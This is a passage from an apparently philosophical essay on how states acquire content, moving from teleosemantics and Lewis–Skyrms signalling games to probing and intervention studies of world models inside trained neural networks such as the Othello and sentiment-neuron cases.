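This seems hard to believe. If a swamp-frog appeared beside a pond and caught a fly, its cell would fire and its tongue would move for exactly the same physical reasons as in an ordinary frog. So if content helps explain the ordinary frog's catch, it seems arbitrary to deny content to the swamp-frog.

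As Landau and Keren report, Shea accepts that a new Swampman has no settled content, but thinks he would acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings and feedback stabilises his behaviour. Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what content is in the actual world, much as chemistry explains what water is, so an imaginary creature does not refute it. A defender could also say that content explains why a frog has a mechanism that suits its pond. The swamp-frog's mechanism suits the pond by luck, so content has nothing of this sort to explain.

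If a part's function depends only on what the part contributes now, the exploitation condition does not need a history. From its first minute, a swamp-rat with a map of the maze would find food more often the better the map matched the maze. But we would again need another way to decide which of the rat's outcomes are successes.

A small network could get the right settings by luck instead of training. Suppose a network has ten connections, each either on or off, and only one of the 1,024 possible settings solves some task. One engineer finds that setting by training, and another happens to get it on the first try by tossing a coin for each connection. On a historical account of function, the states of the trained network have functions and those of the lucky network do not, even though the two networks behave identically.

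The difference may not last long. If the second engineer notices that the lucky network works and keeps it for that reason, its success helps explain why it is still around, and its states can acquire functions. It is odd that deciding to keep a file could give content to the network's states without changing them, but other classifications also depend on history. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, however similar it is to another burn. This dependence seems harder to accept for content because content, unlike being sunburn, was supposed to help explain what the network does.

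### Functions from gradient descent

Engineers train most networks by gradient descent. They choose a loss, which measures how bad the network's outputs are, and calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it. They then adjust every weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the loss L:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Unlike natural selection, this process needs no population or deaths, but it is a clear case of the feedback that Shea accepts as a source of functions. Williams argues that we should look to a language model's training to find out what counts as success for the model, and this can differ between kinds of training, such as next-word prediction and training on human ratings.

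The same idea can apply to a part of a network. A state has the function of doing something if doing it lowered the loss during training and so helped shape the weights that now produce the state. The weights are random at the start, so no state has a function yet, however well it correlates with something. A unit whose activity never affected the loss still has no function when training ends. An engineer can check this by saving the weights at every step or repeating the training without the unit, which is easier than checking how frogs evolved.

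The function depends on the loss the engineer actually used, even if the engineer hoped the network would learn something else. Suppose a network learns to label animals as wolves or dogs, and every wolf in the training pictures stands in snow. A unit that responds to snow will lower the loss, so training will strengthen its effect on the label "wolf". On Neander's view, the unit means what it responds to, which is *snow*, so a picture of a dog in snow causes no error in the unit. On Millikan's view, it means what the output needed in order to be correct, which is *wolf*, so the same picture makes the unit misrepresent. Their dispute therefore remains even when we know the unit's whole history, as nobody does for the frog.

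It does make some progress with the network that mistook an altered picture of a panda for a gibbon. The standard of error in that case seemed to come from the people who labelled the pictures, but feedback can also come from other sources. A robot could learn from its own battery level, for example, and its states could acquire functions in the same way.

### Whether these theories presuppose use

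Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that none of this explains how representation begins. Wu is interested in states that are about something, whose content affects later processing, and that can be wrong by the standards of the system's own organisation. Teleosemantics gives content to a state only if the rest of the system makes the right use of it. Wu grants that natural selection involves no representation, but argues that the right use does, because the system has to use the state as a guide to how things are. Any explanation of how the system came to use states this way will then assume an earlier representational organisation, which would need explaining in turn.

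Wu compares this to explaining the first replicator by appealing to genetic replication, and distinguishes it from the ordinary fact that every theory leaves something unexplained. Wu also doesn't think combining several theories would help, since each relies on the same assumption to explain why a state represents.

The best reply is to describe the use without mentioning content. Suppose that some ancestor of the frog had a cell that responded to small moving spots, and that a mutation connected the cell to a muscle in the mouth. At that point the cell only relayed a signal. Animals with the connection ate a little more and left more offspring, so after many generations the connection was common because it had helped animals eat. The cell now has a function and, according to teleosemantics, a content, although nothing in the earlier steps represented anything. We can watch a similar process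 when a network is trained, since training begins with random weights and each step is arithmetic.

Wu anticipates this kind of answer and objects that a physical story does not explain why the resulting states count as representations. The objection is fair, but it is the job description challenge again. It is about whether teleosemantics defines representation correctly, and a definition can be wrong without being circular. Wu's own comparison also suggests that the problem can be solved, since an explanation of the first replicator can start from ordinary chemistry.

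Wu's argument is stronger against the claim that such a history produces error by the system's own standards. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets may be wrong by the standard of what its ancestors ate, but the account so far gives it no way to detect the error. A rat, by contrast, can change its map when it fails to find food where the map led it. Selection and learning could presumably produce this ability too, by steps that assume no representation, but to answer Wu fully, a teleosemanticist has to say what those steps are.

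## How signals acquire meaning between parts that learn

A state that means *food on the left* is useful to a rat only if some other part of the rat responds by making it turn left. So the part that produces the state and the part that uses it have to suit each other. It is not obvious how they come to suit each other when no explanation of the signals can pass between them.

### Lewis's signalling game

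The philosopher David Lewis gave a simple model of this problem in his 1969 book *Convention*. He began with simple codes like the one in the story of Paul Revere, where one lantern meant that the British were coming by land and two meant by sea (Planer and Godfrey-Smith 2020, *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*). In his model, a sender sees the state of the world but can only send a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both gain if the act fits the state, and neither gains otherwise.

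Suppose food is equally likely to be in the left or the right arm of a maze. One part of a rat's brain detects where the food is and sends signal A or signal B to another part, which turns the rat left or right. Two codes work perfectly:

| | Food on the left | Food on the right |
|---|---|---|
| One code | send A, turn left | send B, turn right |
| The other code | send B, turn left | send A, turn right |

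If both parts swap the signals, the rat finds the food just as often. Nothing about A suits it better to the left than to the right, so its meaning is a convention. The parts can also get stuck in an arrangement that doesn't work. If the sender always sends A, the receiver gains nothing by attending to the signal, and if the receiver ignores the signal, the sender gains nothing by varying it.

Lewis assumed that the sender and receiver are rational and know a good deal about each other. But as Godfrey-Smith (2012) points out in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, such agents already have thoughts that are about things, so the model could not explain where aboutness comes from. The philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped these assumptions and showed that natural selection, or a very simple kind of learning, can produce the coordination that Lewis explained by rational choice.

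### Learning by drawing balls from urns

In the simplest version, the sender has an urn for each state, with balls marked A and B. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls marked "left" and "right". Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the actual state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and turns in the direction marked on it. Both then put their balls back. If the rat found the food, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from.

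We can follow both sets of urns with four numbers. When the rat succeeds by turning left after signal A, the sender adds an A ball to its "food on the left" urn and the receiver adds a "left" ball to its A urn, so these two counts are always equal. In the table, "left–A" is this shared count, and the last column gives the chance of success in the next round.

| Round | Food | Signal | Turn | left–A | left–B | right–A | right–B | Next success |
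|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | left | A | left | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 51% |
| 2 | right | A | left | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 51% |
| 3 | right | B | right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 56% |
| 4 | left | A | left | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 59% |

The chance success in round 1 made A slightly more likely to go with the left. The failure in round 2 changed nothing. By round 4, the parts were moving towards one of the two codes, though neither had any information that a code existed. If the rat had first succeeded with B on the left, they would probably have moved towards the other code.

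Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that this process works. When the two states are equally likely, the proportion of successful rounds approaches 1 with probability 1, and each code emerges with probability 1/2. The proof follows the quantity

Q = (left–A × right–B) − (left–B × right–A)

where each term is now a proportion of the total. Q is 0 when the signals carry no information about the food. Learning can settle down only where Q is 0 or at one of the two codes. But if Q is above 0, it rises on average, and if it is below 0, it falls on average. The uninformative arrangements are therefore unstable, and chance pushes the process off them.

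### Codes that stay imperfect

The guarantee doesn't extend to larger games. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the same learning rule for a million rounds per run, in games with equal numbers of states, signals and acts. The parts failed to reach a good code in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. A run counted as a failure if its success rate was below 80%, although the breakdown of the eight-state runs suggests that their cut-off was really 87.5%.

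In the failed three-state runs, one signal covered two states and the other two signals both stood for the third state. The receiver guessed whenever it got the shared signal, so about two thirds of rounds succeeded. To fix this, both parts would have to change together. If only the sender began using one of the duplicate signals for one of the other two states, the receiver would still take that signal to be about the third state, as Barrett and Zollman (2008) explain in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*. Success would then fall from 2/3 to 1/2 if the receiver had been guessing evenly. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that learning can end in such imperfect codes with positive probability for any larger number of states.

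Learners also reach a full code less often when the states have unequal probabilities. Barrett found that 92 of 100 three-state runs reached a full code when the states were equally likely. This fell to 69 when their probabilities were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and to none when they were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. In the last case, the receiver can succeed 80% of the time by ignoring the signal, so there is little pressure to do better. In the experiments in *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), small groups of people quickly settled on conventions in the simplest game, but they too did so less often with more states or unequal probabilities.

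Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning is a "moral certainty", and later withdrew the claim in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*. But imperfect codes arise partly because the learning rule is crude. When Barrett's players also removed a ball after each failure, the proportion of successful four-state runs rose from 78% to 99%. Removing two balls lowered it to 76%, because the players then also lost habits that worked.

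### What the signals say

Skyrms also proposed a measure of what a particular signal says. Its informational content is the list of changes it makes to the probabilities of the states, where the entry for each state *s* is

log₂ ( P(s | signal) / P(s) )

If the frog's cell is right about flies 90% of the time, in a pond where a fly is present half the time, its firing raises the probability of a fly from 0.5 to 0.9, a change of log₂(0.9/0.5), or about +0.85 bits. The probability of no fly drops from 0.5 to 0.1, a change of log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32 bits. The content of the firing is therefore the list ⟨+0.85, −2.32⟩. The average of the entries, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.53 bits, the same as the mutual information between the cell and flies. Unlike the average, the list shows which state the signal favours.

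Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, not how much the probabilities have changed. A weather report that gives a 50% chance of rain is useful even if 50% is the usual figure. He would instead list the new probabilities, here ⟨0.9, 0.1⟩.

On either version, it is hard to see how a signal could be false. Skyrms says that a signal has ordinary propositional content, such as *there is a fly*, only when it reduces the probability of some states to 0. Like information on Dretske's account, such content can't be false. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, argues that Skyrms's account therefore has the usual trouble explaining misrepresentation. Skyrms does allow for "misinformation", when a signal raises the probability of a state that isn't actual. But a signal can do this without being false. A weather forecaster who correctly gives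 a 90% chance of rain raises the probability of rain even on the days that stay dry.

Informational content also does not depend on what the receiver does. If the sender uses A and B reliably but the receiver always turns the wrong way, the rat starves, even though the signals have exactly the same informational content as in a perfect code.

### Functional content

In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) keep informational content but add a second kind of content, which depends on why the signal stays in use. A signal has this second kind only if selection or learning keeps the sender and receiver in an equilibrium, where neither would gain if it alone changed its behaviour. The receiver must also respond differently to the signal than to at least one other signal.

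To calculate this functional content, we first find each party's baseline, the average payoff it would get if the receiver ignored signals and always took the best single act. For each state in which both parties do better than their baselines, we multiply the smaller of the two gains by the probability of that state given the signal. All other states get 0. We then divide each result by the sum of the results so that they add up to 1.

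Female *Photinus* fireflies flash to attract mates, and predatory female *Photuris* fireflies copy the flash and eat the males that come. If 80% of these flashes come from willing mates and 20% from predators, each flash carries the information that its source is a mate with probability 0.8 and a predator with probability 0.2, whoever sends it. If that were its meaning, no flash could be a lie. In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) accept that equating meaning with information would rule out falsehood in such cases. This is the disjunction problem again, with *mate or predator* in place of *dog or horse in poor light*.

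Functional content gives a better answer. A male firefly and his mate both do better if he approaches her flash than if he ignores it, but if he approaches a predator's flash, only the predator gains. The content depends only on the case where both sides gain, so the flash means *willing mate*, and the predator's flash is false.

The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises the question of whether a lure still counts as deceptive once it is a stable part of the system, and quotes the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, who deny that the predator's flash is really deceptive. But the predator's flash works only because mates also flash. If mates stopped, males would eventually stop coming and the lure would fail, whereas males would still approach flashes if predators disappeared. This resembles the dependence Fodor proposed between horses and dogs, except that here we can explain why it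 holds without mentioning meaning.

Skyrms and Barrett simulated a similar case, based on capuchin monkeys that give false alarms to steal food. A sender and receiver first learned an alarm code with urns. The sender then gained another part that could give the predator signal when there was food to steal but no predator. This part earned a reward if the receiver fled, and it learned to lie in about 90% of its chances. The code usually survived, but it broke down if chances to lie came up much more than a quarter of the time.

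A signal can be self-serving without being deceptive. In one of Skyrms's examples, the sender uses the same signal in two states, which leads the receiver to choose an act with a payoff of 10 for the sender and 8 for the receiver. If the receiver knew the state, it would choose an act with a payoff of 2 for the sender and 10 for the receiver. Skyrms calls this deception because the signal always raises the probability of a state that isn't actual. For Shea and colleagues, the signal means that one of the two states holds, which is true, and the sender is only withholding which one. That seems right, since the receiver still does better than it would without signals.

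However, Shea and colleagues' definition also makes some signals false that don't seem to be. They describe a game with three equally likely states but only two signals, in which the sender and receiver always get the same payoff. One signal covers states 1 and 2, and the receiver's response to it yields a payoff of 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The baseline payoff is also 4, so the response gains nothing over the baseline in state 2, and the signal's functional content is *state 1*. The signal is therefore false whenever the sender uses it in state 2, although the sender and receiver are doing as well as they can with two signals. If the payoff in state 2 were 4.1, the content would be *state 1 or state 2* and the same signal would be true. Shea and colleagues don't draw this consequence, but they present the definition as provisional.

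Skyrms and Barrett suggest taking a signal's content from situations in which the sender and receiver have the same interests. This also makes the predator's flash false, and in the three-state game the content would presumably be *state 1 or state 2*. But the proposal doesn't cover signals between parties whose interests never coincide.

### Senders and receivers inside one system

The game fits the rat because one part of its brain detects the food and another turns its body. Most parts of a brain or a neural network do neither. A middle layer of a network receives numbers from the layer before it and passes numbers to the layer after it, so its only "act" is to send another signal.

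In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) considers chains in which one individual sees the state and signals to a second, which signals to a third, which acts. The second may translate the signal it receives into a different code. In simulations, simple reinforcement still produced a working system.

We can extend functional content to such a chain. Suppose that A makes the middle part send X, and X makes the last part turn the rat left. Sending X helps the rat only because of what the last part does, and only when the food is on the left. If the sender mistakenly sends A when the food is on the right, the rat turns left and finds nothing. The reward depends on where the food is, so the food's location explains why the chain keeps working. X therefore means *the food is on the left* rather than *the sender sent A*, even though it goes with A at least as reliably as with the food.

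Godfrey-Smith doubts that neurons in brains like ours fit the sender-receiver model, though he thinks the division between sender and receiver roughly matches the one between perception and action. He also suggests that memory can be seen as a message from a present self to a future one. In an artificial network, we could draw the line between sender and receiver after any layer, and the signals that cross it are long lists of numbers rather than a choice between A and B. An urn player finds out only whether the round succeeded, whereas gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every weight. This should make it easier for layers to adapt to each other, but the urn theorems do not cover gradient descent.

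Researchers have also trained separate networks to play signalling games. In a version that Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues introduced in 2017, a sender network receives two photographs, one labelled as the target, and sends a single symbol to a receiver network. The receiver gets the same photographs without the label and has to pick out the target. Both networks get a reward if the receiver is right. They learn to do this well, and their symbols can appear to mean things like *dog* or *car*.

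In *How agents see things* (2018), Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni compared the internal states of a sender and a receiver, two networks rewarded when the sender's symbols helped the receiver pick the right picture. The networks had come to treat the same pictures as similar, but these similarities did not reflect what kinds of object the pictures showed. After training only on photographs, the networks could even play successfully with images of random noise. Low-level visual differences were apparently enough to earn the reward during training. On a functional account, then, a symbol that often went with pictures of dogs would probably mean something about the pattern in the picture rather than *dog*.

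## Looking for world models inside trained networks

In the picture game, a symbol could seem to mean *dog* until someone tested the networks on random noise. Researchers can misread activations inside a single network in the same way, so they need to test both what the activations track and whether the rest of the network uses them.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple function trained to predict some feature of the world from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that reads the moves of a board game keeps track of the board. The researcher can record the activations at many points in many games, pair each recording with the actual board position, train the probe on most of these pairs and test it on the rest. If the probe usually predicts the position correctly in the test pairs, the activations covary with the position.

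The probe also learns, so it may have learned to work out the feature for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They trained probes to find the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave the probes a "control task", in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well at this task only by memorising which word has which label.

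| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on parts of speech, but the second is so good at memorising that we can infer little about ELMo from its score. Flexible alignment maps caused the same problem in the non-linear representation dilemma. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's scores on the real task and the control task its "selectivity". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of networks, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the feature. That seems right if "encode" means carrying the information in an accessible form, but the network might still not use it.

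To test whether a network uses the information it carries about a feature, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activations while the network is running, then check whether the output changes as one would expect if the feature itself had changed.

### A definition of "world model"

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, based a definition on these practices. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner, the world W is a real living room. The camera is the observation function α, which turns the state of the room into the network's input X. The network then turns X into an output Y, the commands to the motors.

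Next, split the network at some layer. The first part, f₁, takes the input to the activations Z at that layer, and the second part, f₂, takes those activations to the output. Finally, choose a simplified world M, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, and a function φ that takes each state of the real room to the matching position on the plan. The activations contain the world model M if there is a simple function g, in effect a probe, such that for every state *w* of the world

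g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Photographing the room, running the first part of the network on the photograph and applying the probe to the result gives the same position as looking at the room and marking the plan directly. For real networks, the two positions need to match only approximately.

Both g and φ have to be simple, because unrestricted mappings would make the definition trivial, as they did with Putnam's rock. Researchers usually require g to be linear. Simplicity is harder to define for φ when nobody can describe the world mathematically, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest using functions that people can understand.

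They add further conditions to exclude trivial cases:

- A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could read M directly from the input. If the camera image had the robot's coordinates printed in the corner, finding them in the activations would show nothing about f₁.
- It is "emergent" if no equally simple function could read M from the output. A network trained to report the robot's position has to contain that position somewhere.
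- It is "causal" if M determines some aspect of the output, so that changing M inside the network changes that aspect predictably. If M determines the whole output, the model is causally complete.

It is easy to fail the first of these conditions without noticing. Floris Takens proved that a long enough record of a single measurement of a changing system usually contains a distorted copy of the whole system's behaviour. A network given such a record could seem to have reconstructed the system even though its input already contained the reconstruction.

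The basic definition requires covariation, and also correspondence if M has a structure, as a floor plan does. The causal condition adds use, but neither requires function. If the equation fails on a particular occasion, we could say that the network has misrepresented the room, but only because a researcher chose φ as the standard. The definition is also weaker than Craik's idea of a model, since it doesn't require the network to predict what would happen if the robot moved.

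### The sentiment neuron

In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found that one unit's activation indicated very reliably whether a review was favourable. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg fit this finding into their definition.

| Part of the definition | In this case |
|---|---|
| World W | people writing reviews, including their feelings |
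| Observation α | writing and collecting the reviews |
| Input X | the text of a review |
| Activations Z | the activations of all the units |
| Probe g | picking out one unit |
| Simplified world M | the writer's sentiment |
| Function φ | a human reader's judgement of the sentiment |
| Output Y | the next character |

Picking out one unit is about as simple as a probe can be, so the probe can't be computing much itself. The model is also emergent, because nobody could tell a reviewer's mood from the next letter. Whether it is learned depends on how we describe the input. A simple function of the raw characters would presumably predict mood badly, but a simple function of word counts would do fairly well, since pleased customers write "love" more often than "refund".

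The network wrote unfavourable reviews when Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at 0, and favourable ones when they fixed it at 1. This is evidence that the network uses the unit, although the model is not causally complete, because mood alone doesn't determine the next letter. A later paper questioned the unit's role in prediction, but its results were unclear. The unit plausibly also has a function, because training reduced prediction errors and a reviewer's mood helps to predict what comes next.

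But the unit might track how positive the wording is rather than how the writer feels. The two nearly always go together in reviews, and both descriptions fit the intervention. A sarcastic review would help to tell them apart.

### A board that the network never saw

Othello is a game on a board of 64 squares. Each move places a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs and changes their colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the current colours. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 20 million move lists from games of random legal play, with no information about the rules or the existence of a board. After training, its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. It had not just memorised games, because a network trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening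 moves still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

A probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. So the activations covary with the board, mostly because of training.

The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as mistakes both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the change. For boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

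This is good evidence of use, especially for the impossible boards, which can't have appeared in the network's training. It also supports correspondence. Whether a move is legal depends on a whole line of discs, so to respond correctly when one disc changes, the network has to combine information about that disc and its neighbours roughly as the rules do. There is some support for function too, because keeping track of the board helps to predict legal moves, which is what training rewarded. However, the interventions were made on the finished network, not at stages of its training.

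Linear probes for black, white and empty squares did badly, which suggested that the network encoded the board non-linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the problem was the choice of labels. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and its activations distinguish the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% when the labels were colours. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer also changed the network's representation of the board, and worked as well as the earlier method. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher's labels differ from the distinctions the network encodes.

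Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the first one where the probe could read the whole board. It may be using a shortcut when few squares are empty. But changing the network's internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

Later results are mixed. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without supervision. The features were also very similar across models. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took a network that predicted moves well and trained it further to output the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently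 had the same legal moves as the right one. They concluded that such a network often recovers only "enough of" the board to work out the next move. This fits the functional account well, because training never penalised a mistake about a disc if the mistake didn't change which moves were legal.

### Place and time in language models

Language models are a harder case because nobody can write down the world behind their text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict latitude and longitude. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the largest model scored 0.91 for these places and 0.84 for when historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within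 New York City.

Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a probe could get such results even if the model had no map. If the activations merely indicated which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates and supply the geography itself. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. The probes did worse on the missing country but still much better than chance, and tended to put it in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself had learned spatial features. They also found individual units that tracked place or time, and basic interventions on these units gave some evidence that the model used them.

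Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubted that this met their "learned" condition, because statistics about which words occur together already contain some geographic information. Barenholtz (2026) tested the point in *World Properties without World Models* by repeating the analysis with static word vectors. These are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words a word appears near, with no further processing of the name. The comparison also included static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places and people that share a name.

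| Source of the numbers | R² for latitude | R² for year of death | Typical error for places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.54 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.80 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 758 km |

Guessing that each place's latitude is the average for places in its country would give an R² of 0.96. So a probe could score 0.89 with little information beyond the country. When Barenholtz removed everything about the country that a linear function could read from Llama-2's activations, R² fell to 0.01 or less. A probe trained on what was left could still put places within a country in roughly the right order from north to south (a correlation of 0.55). But when the probes had to predict places on a continent missing from their training, they did worse than guessing the average, whichever source of numbers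 they used.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for such patterns. In both word vectors and large language models, the months form a circle, historical dates lie along a curve, and places form a curved sheet like a map. The paper proves that simple statistics about which words occur together produce these shapes in word vectors, and finds that its predictions also hold in larger models.

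The language model had to learn from its training text which words tend to appear near a name like "Lyon", because the name itself doesn't contain that information. These results show that learning such associations is enough for much of what looked like a map. The experiments therefore support covariation, and a rough correspondence that is strongest at the scale of countries. But as with Williams's example of colour words, the activations might match the world only because they match how people write about it. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models, and notes that this kind of comparison can't test interventions.

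### Good directions from an incoherent map

A network can predict almost perfectly without any model of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picked columns at random, without tracking the game, would nearly always make a legal move because the columns are rarely full.

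They tested longer sequences to avoid being fooled in this way. Two routes through a city that end at the same corner leave the same onward journeys possible, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same ones after either route. They trained networks on directions between points in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Some networks saw only the shortest routes and others saw random ones.

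| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the location | Same continuations after two routes to one place | Trip still valid with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path in 97% of new trips, so by most ordinary tests it had learned the city's layout. But when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by another legal one, it almost never completed a valid trip. The researchers also tried to draw a map from the directions given by the network trained on random routes, but they had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Correct directions with random errors added at the network's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

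This is a clear case of covariation without much correspondence. A probe could read the current location from the activations, but the network didn't reliably connect locations the way the streets do. The training data seem to matter a lot. On the same tests, the Othello network trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did poorly, although earlier tests had shown little difference between them. Random routes and games include streets and positions that sensible drivers and players avoid, so training on them may make a network more likely to learn the whole structure.

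### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked a similar question about physics. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the positions of planets with an R² above 0.9999. To test whether it had learned Newton's laws, they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and looked at how it extrapolated. A network that already used Newton's laws should learn this task easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

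The team then searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. In Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and in three of them the force didn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time. The differing formulas suggest that the network didn't use a single law to make its predictions. They may not be laws that the network follows, because a search will fit different formulas to different samples of poor predictions.

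In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing indicated that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring positions. It had only partly learned which symbols stood for nearby positions, so it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

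The activations contained different information depending on how many past positions the network received. With the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the shape less well. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of world model Keplerian and the second Newtonian, because Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses and Isaac Newton later explained them by gravity. The Keplerian network made better predictions over long periods.

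The first study therefore doesn't show that a network with no Newtonian model has no model of orbits. However, the evidence for the Newtonian model comes from probes, which support covariation but not use. The "emergent" condition also matters, because a planet's last two positions and its next one almost determine its acceleration by simple subtraction. A linear probe might therefore find the direction and strength of the force along each axis in any layer that contained all three positions, whether or not the network had calculated a force. Reading a force from activations also doesn't test how a network extrapolates, so we don't know whether the new network would pass the original test.

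### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Two networks with exactly the same output can differ greatly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and give its colour, so each network draws a single picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained another by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Because the only inputs are pixel coordinates, they could display every unit's activity as a picture and see how each network built up the image.

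The evolved network built the skull largely from orderly, reusable parts, but the trained one didn't. Kumar and colleagues call this disorder "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, like learning addition once for physics and again for accounting. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, so that changing the hair colour in a picture also changes the trees in the background. Changing a single weight was much more likely to vary the picture in a meaningful way in the evolved networks than in the trained ones.

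Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training towards one fixed objective tends to produce such disorder, perhaps including in large language models. They don't claim that gradient descent must have this effect, and the evidence so far comes mostly from small networks that draw one picture each. But the comparison does show that networks can give the same correct output for every possible input and still be organised differently. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as the gap between networks that are equivalent when we only observe them and networks that remain equivalent when we intervene.

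Duede (2023) argued in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that we have no good general reason to think the parts of a trained network mirror the parts of what it models. On this view, trained networks are more like highly idealised scientific models, which represent a system as a whole without matching it part by part. The trained skull network fits this description well, but the Othello network is an exception, at least for the discs on its board.

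A fractured network might still represent the world. If it has two separate mechanisms for addition, it may represent addition twice, and badly. But having separate mechanisms makes interventions harder to interpret. A researcher who changes one mechanism will affect only the answers that depend on it. If the other answers stay the same, that could mean the network doesn't use that mechanism, or uses it only some of the time.

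## What a system can learn about the source of unlabelled input

A researcher who probes an Othello network can compare its activations with the board, but the network has only lists of moves. Similarly, a rat's brain has access to the maze only through signals from its senses. In the signalling games, the designer had already divided the world into the relevant states by giving the sender one urn for food on the left and another for food on the right. A system that starts with unlabelled signals has to find such divisions itself.

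### How much, but not what

Heinz von Foerster (1973), in *On Constructing a Reality*, stated the problem as a "principle of undifferentiated encoding". A nerve cell's response reflects how strongly something has stimulated a point on the body, but not what that thing was. When light reaches a rod in the retina, cells further along fire at a rate that depends on the light's intensity. Pressure on the skin also makes a touch receptor fire faster. The pulses are alike in both cases, so they don't show whether light or pressure caused them.

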